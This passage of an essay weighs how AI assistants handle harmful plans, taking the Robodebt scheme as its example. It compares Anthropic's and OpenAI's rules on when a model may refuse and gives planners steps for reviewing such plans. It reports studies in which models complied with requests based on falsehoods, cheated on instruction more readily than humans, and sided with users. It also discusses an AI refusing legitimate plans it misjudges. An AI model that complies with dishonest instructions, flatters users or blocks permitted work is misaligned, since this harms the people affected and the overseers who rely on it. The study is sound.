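Models also have trouble knowing what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave them problems that lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but scored only 40–50% on logic and planning. But asking can help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) found that letting programming agents question the user about vague instructions improved their results by up to 74%.

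The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tests also concern small mistakes that are quick to recognise. A model that detects a false theorem might still accept a minister's account of what her policy is for, since she has more information about it than the model does.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's final goals as well as the immediate request. Someone who wants help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If a plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the person's decision. It may also refuse, as a conscientious objector, to take part in something it finds unethical. Anthropic wants it to object openly, ideally before starting the work,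 and for now to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, overlaps with much of this. If a conversation seems to be heading away from a user's long-term goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's choice. Models should also avoid flattery, and state assumptions or ask questions when a request is unclear. But OpenAI doesn't want a model to pursue moral aims of its own. A model shouldn't act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to, because OpenAI wants AI to influence society through legitimate processes.

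The difference would matter if an official heard the objections to averaging and told the model to write the program anyway. Claude would have some room to refuse on its own judgement. A model that followed OpenAI's approach would refuse mainly if the request broke one of the company's rules. Anthropic's approach could stop more bad plans, but it could also stop good ones that the model misjudges. Both companies tell their models to avoid harming third parties. But the people who would receive the letters aren't part of the conversation, so the model relies on what the official says about them and what it can infer.

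### Reviewing a plan made with AI

A planner can't assume that an AI system will detect a bad goal, so she needs a way to check the goal herself. Some evidence supports each of the five steps below, but nobody has tested them together.

A planner can start by writing down the goal the task is meant to serve and giving it to the assistant along with the task. For Robodebt, that goal might have been "collect what people owe and no more". Anyone who reads it next to the averaging rule might see that they conflict. In Paul Nutt's study of business decisions, those that began with an objective lasted better than those that began with a problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments document the basis for their assumptions, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

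A next step is to ask the model for the strongest case against the goal and a list of the people who would lose. Inviting a model to disagree can make a large difference. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with requests for medical advice based on an obvious falsehood, such as telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT models complied every time. When the prompt invited them to refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first, they refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. The models had already learned these facts, so the improvement may be smaller for a complicated policy. Because models tend to take the user's side, it also helps to start a new conversation and describe the plan from the point of view of someone it would hurt.

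The planner should then hear from the people affected, because they know things that the assistant doesn't. Robodebt's recipients, for example, knew when they had worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and frontline staff while designing new programmes. A letter inviting objections isn't enough, since Community Legal Centres Australia reports that some recipients couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Asking a model to play a recipient isn't enough either, because it may produce plausible complaints but miss the ones recipients actually have.

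It is safer to proceed in reversible stages and check the results of each before starting the next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on the machine not acting faster than its supervisor can follow. Robodebt began with a pilot, but a pilot is useful only if someone looks for the right failure. If staff had compared 200 randomly chosen demands with payslips, the chance of finding no false ones would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000, even if only one demand in twenty was false. Small stages also limit irreversible harm.

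Finally, it helps to decide in advance what would make you stop. A department could commit to suspending all letters if more than 2% of a random sample was wrong. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), people put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand. Someone outside the planning team should do the measuring. The department paused Robodebt in January 2017, but the scheme resumed after the Ombudsman, whom Wilson had misled, investigated it and found that it was operating lawfully. The Royal Commission recommended that an independent body monitor and audit automated decisions.

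All this takes time that would be wasted on a small, easily reversed task. It also relies on planners wanting to know whether they are wrong, and an official who hides legal advice from ministers will not ask his assistant for the case against his plan.

### When subordinates can no longer refuse

Carrying out a bad plan has usually required many people, and some of them have objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department that ran Robodebt, sent detailed criticisms of the scheme to the head of the department in 2017. Her objections didn't stop it, but they were evidence of what the leadership had been told. She later testified to the Royal Commission.

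AI systems seem more likely than people to do as they're told. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had participants delegate a task in which cheating paid. AI models were far more likely than human agents to comply when told to cheat outright. Adding ethical warnings reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The people delegating also cheated more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as maximising profit, without spelling out the dishonest part.

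The number of independent decision-makers also matters. Suppose each of 100 clerks has a 2% chance of publicly refusing to send false demands, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work, they will tend to respond alike, so the chance may be close to 2%. Clerks aren't fully independent either, but their influence on one another can make refusal spread. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock when an experimenter told them to. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 gave that shock.

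People can't be relied on to refuse. Most of Robodebt's staff carried out their instructions, as did most of the doctors told to sterilise patients and the officials told to collect grain during the Great Leap Forward. A well-designed AI might refuse more consistently, and if it did, all its copies would refuse too. Anthropic hopes for something like this with illegitimate seizures of power. Its constitution notes that these have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that could withhold it. But this check depends on how one company trains its model, and it fails if the planner switches to a more obedient one.

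Less dramatic resistance would disappear too. A village official who collected only half his grain quota, or a teacher who ignored pupils whispering in dialect, made a bad plan less harmful without openly refusing to carry it out. An organisation that automates such jobs could keep part of this protection by having people with experience of the work review a sample of cases and letting them halt the process without penalty.
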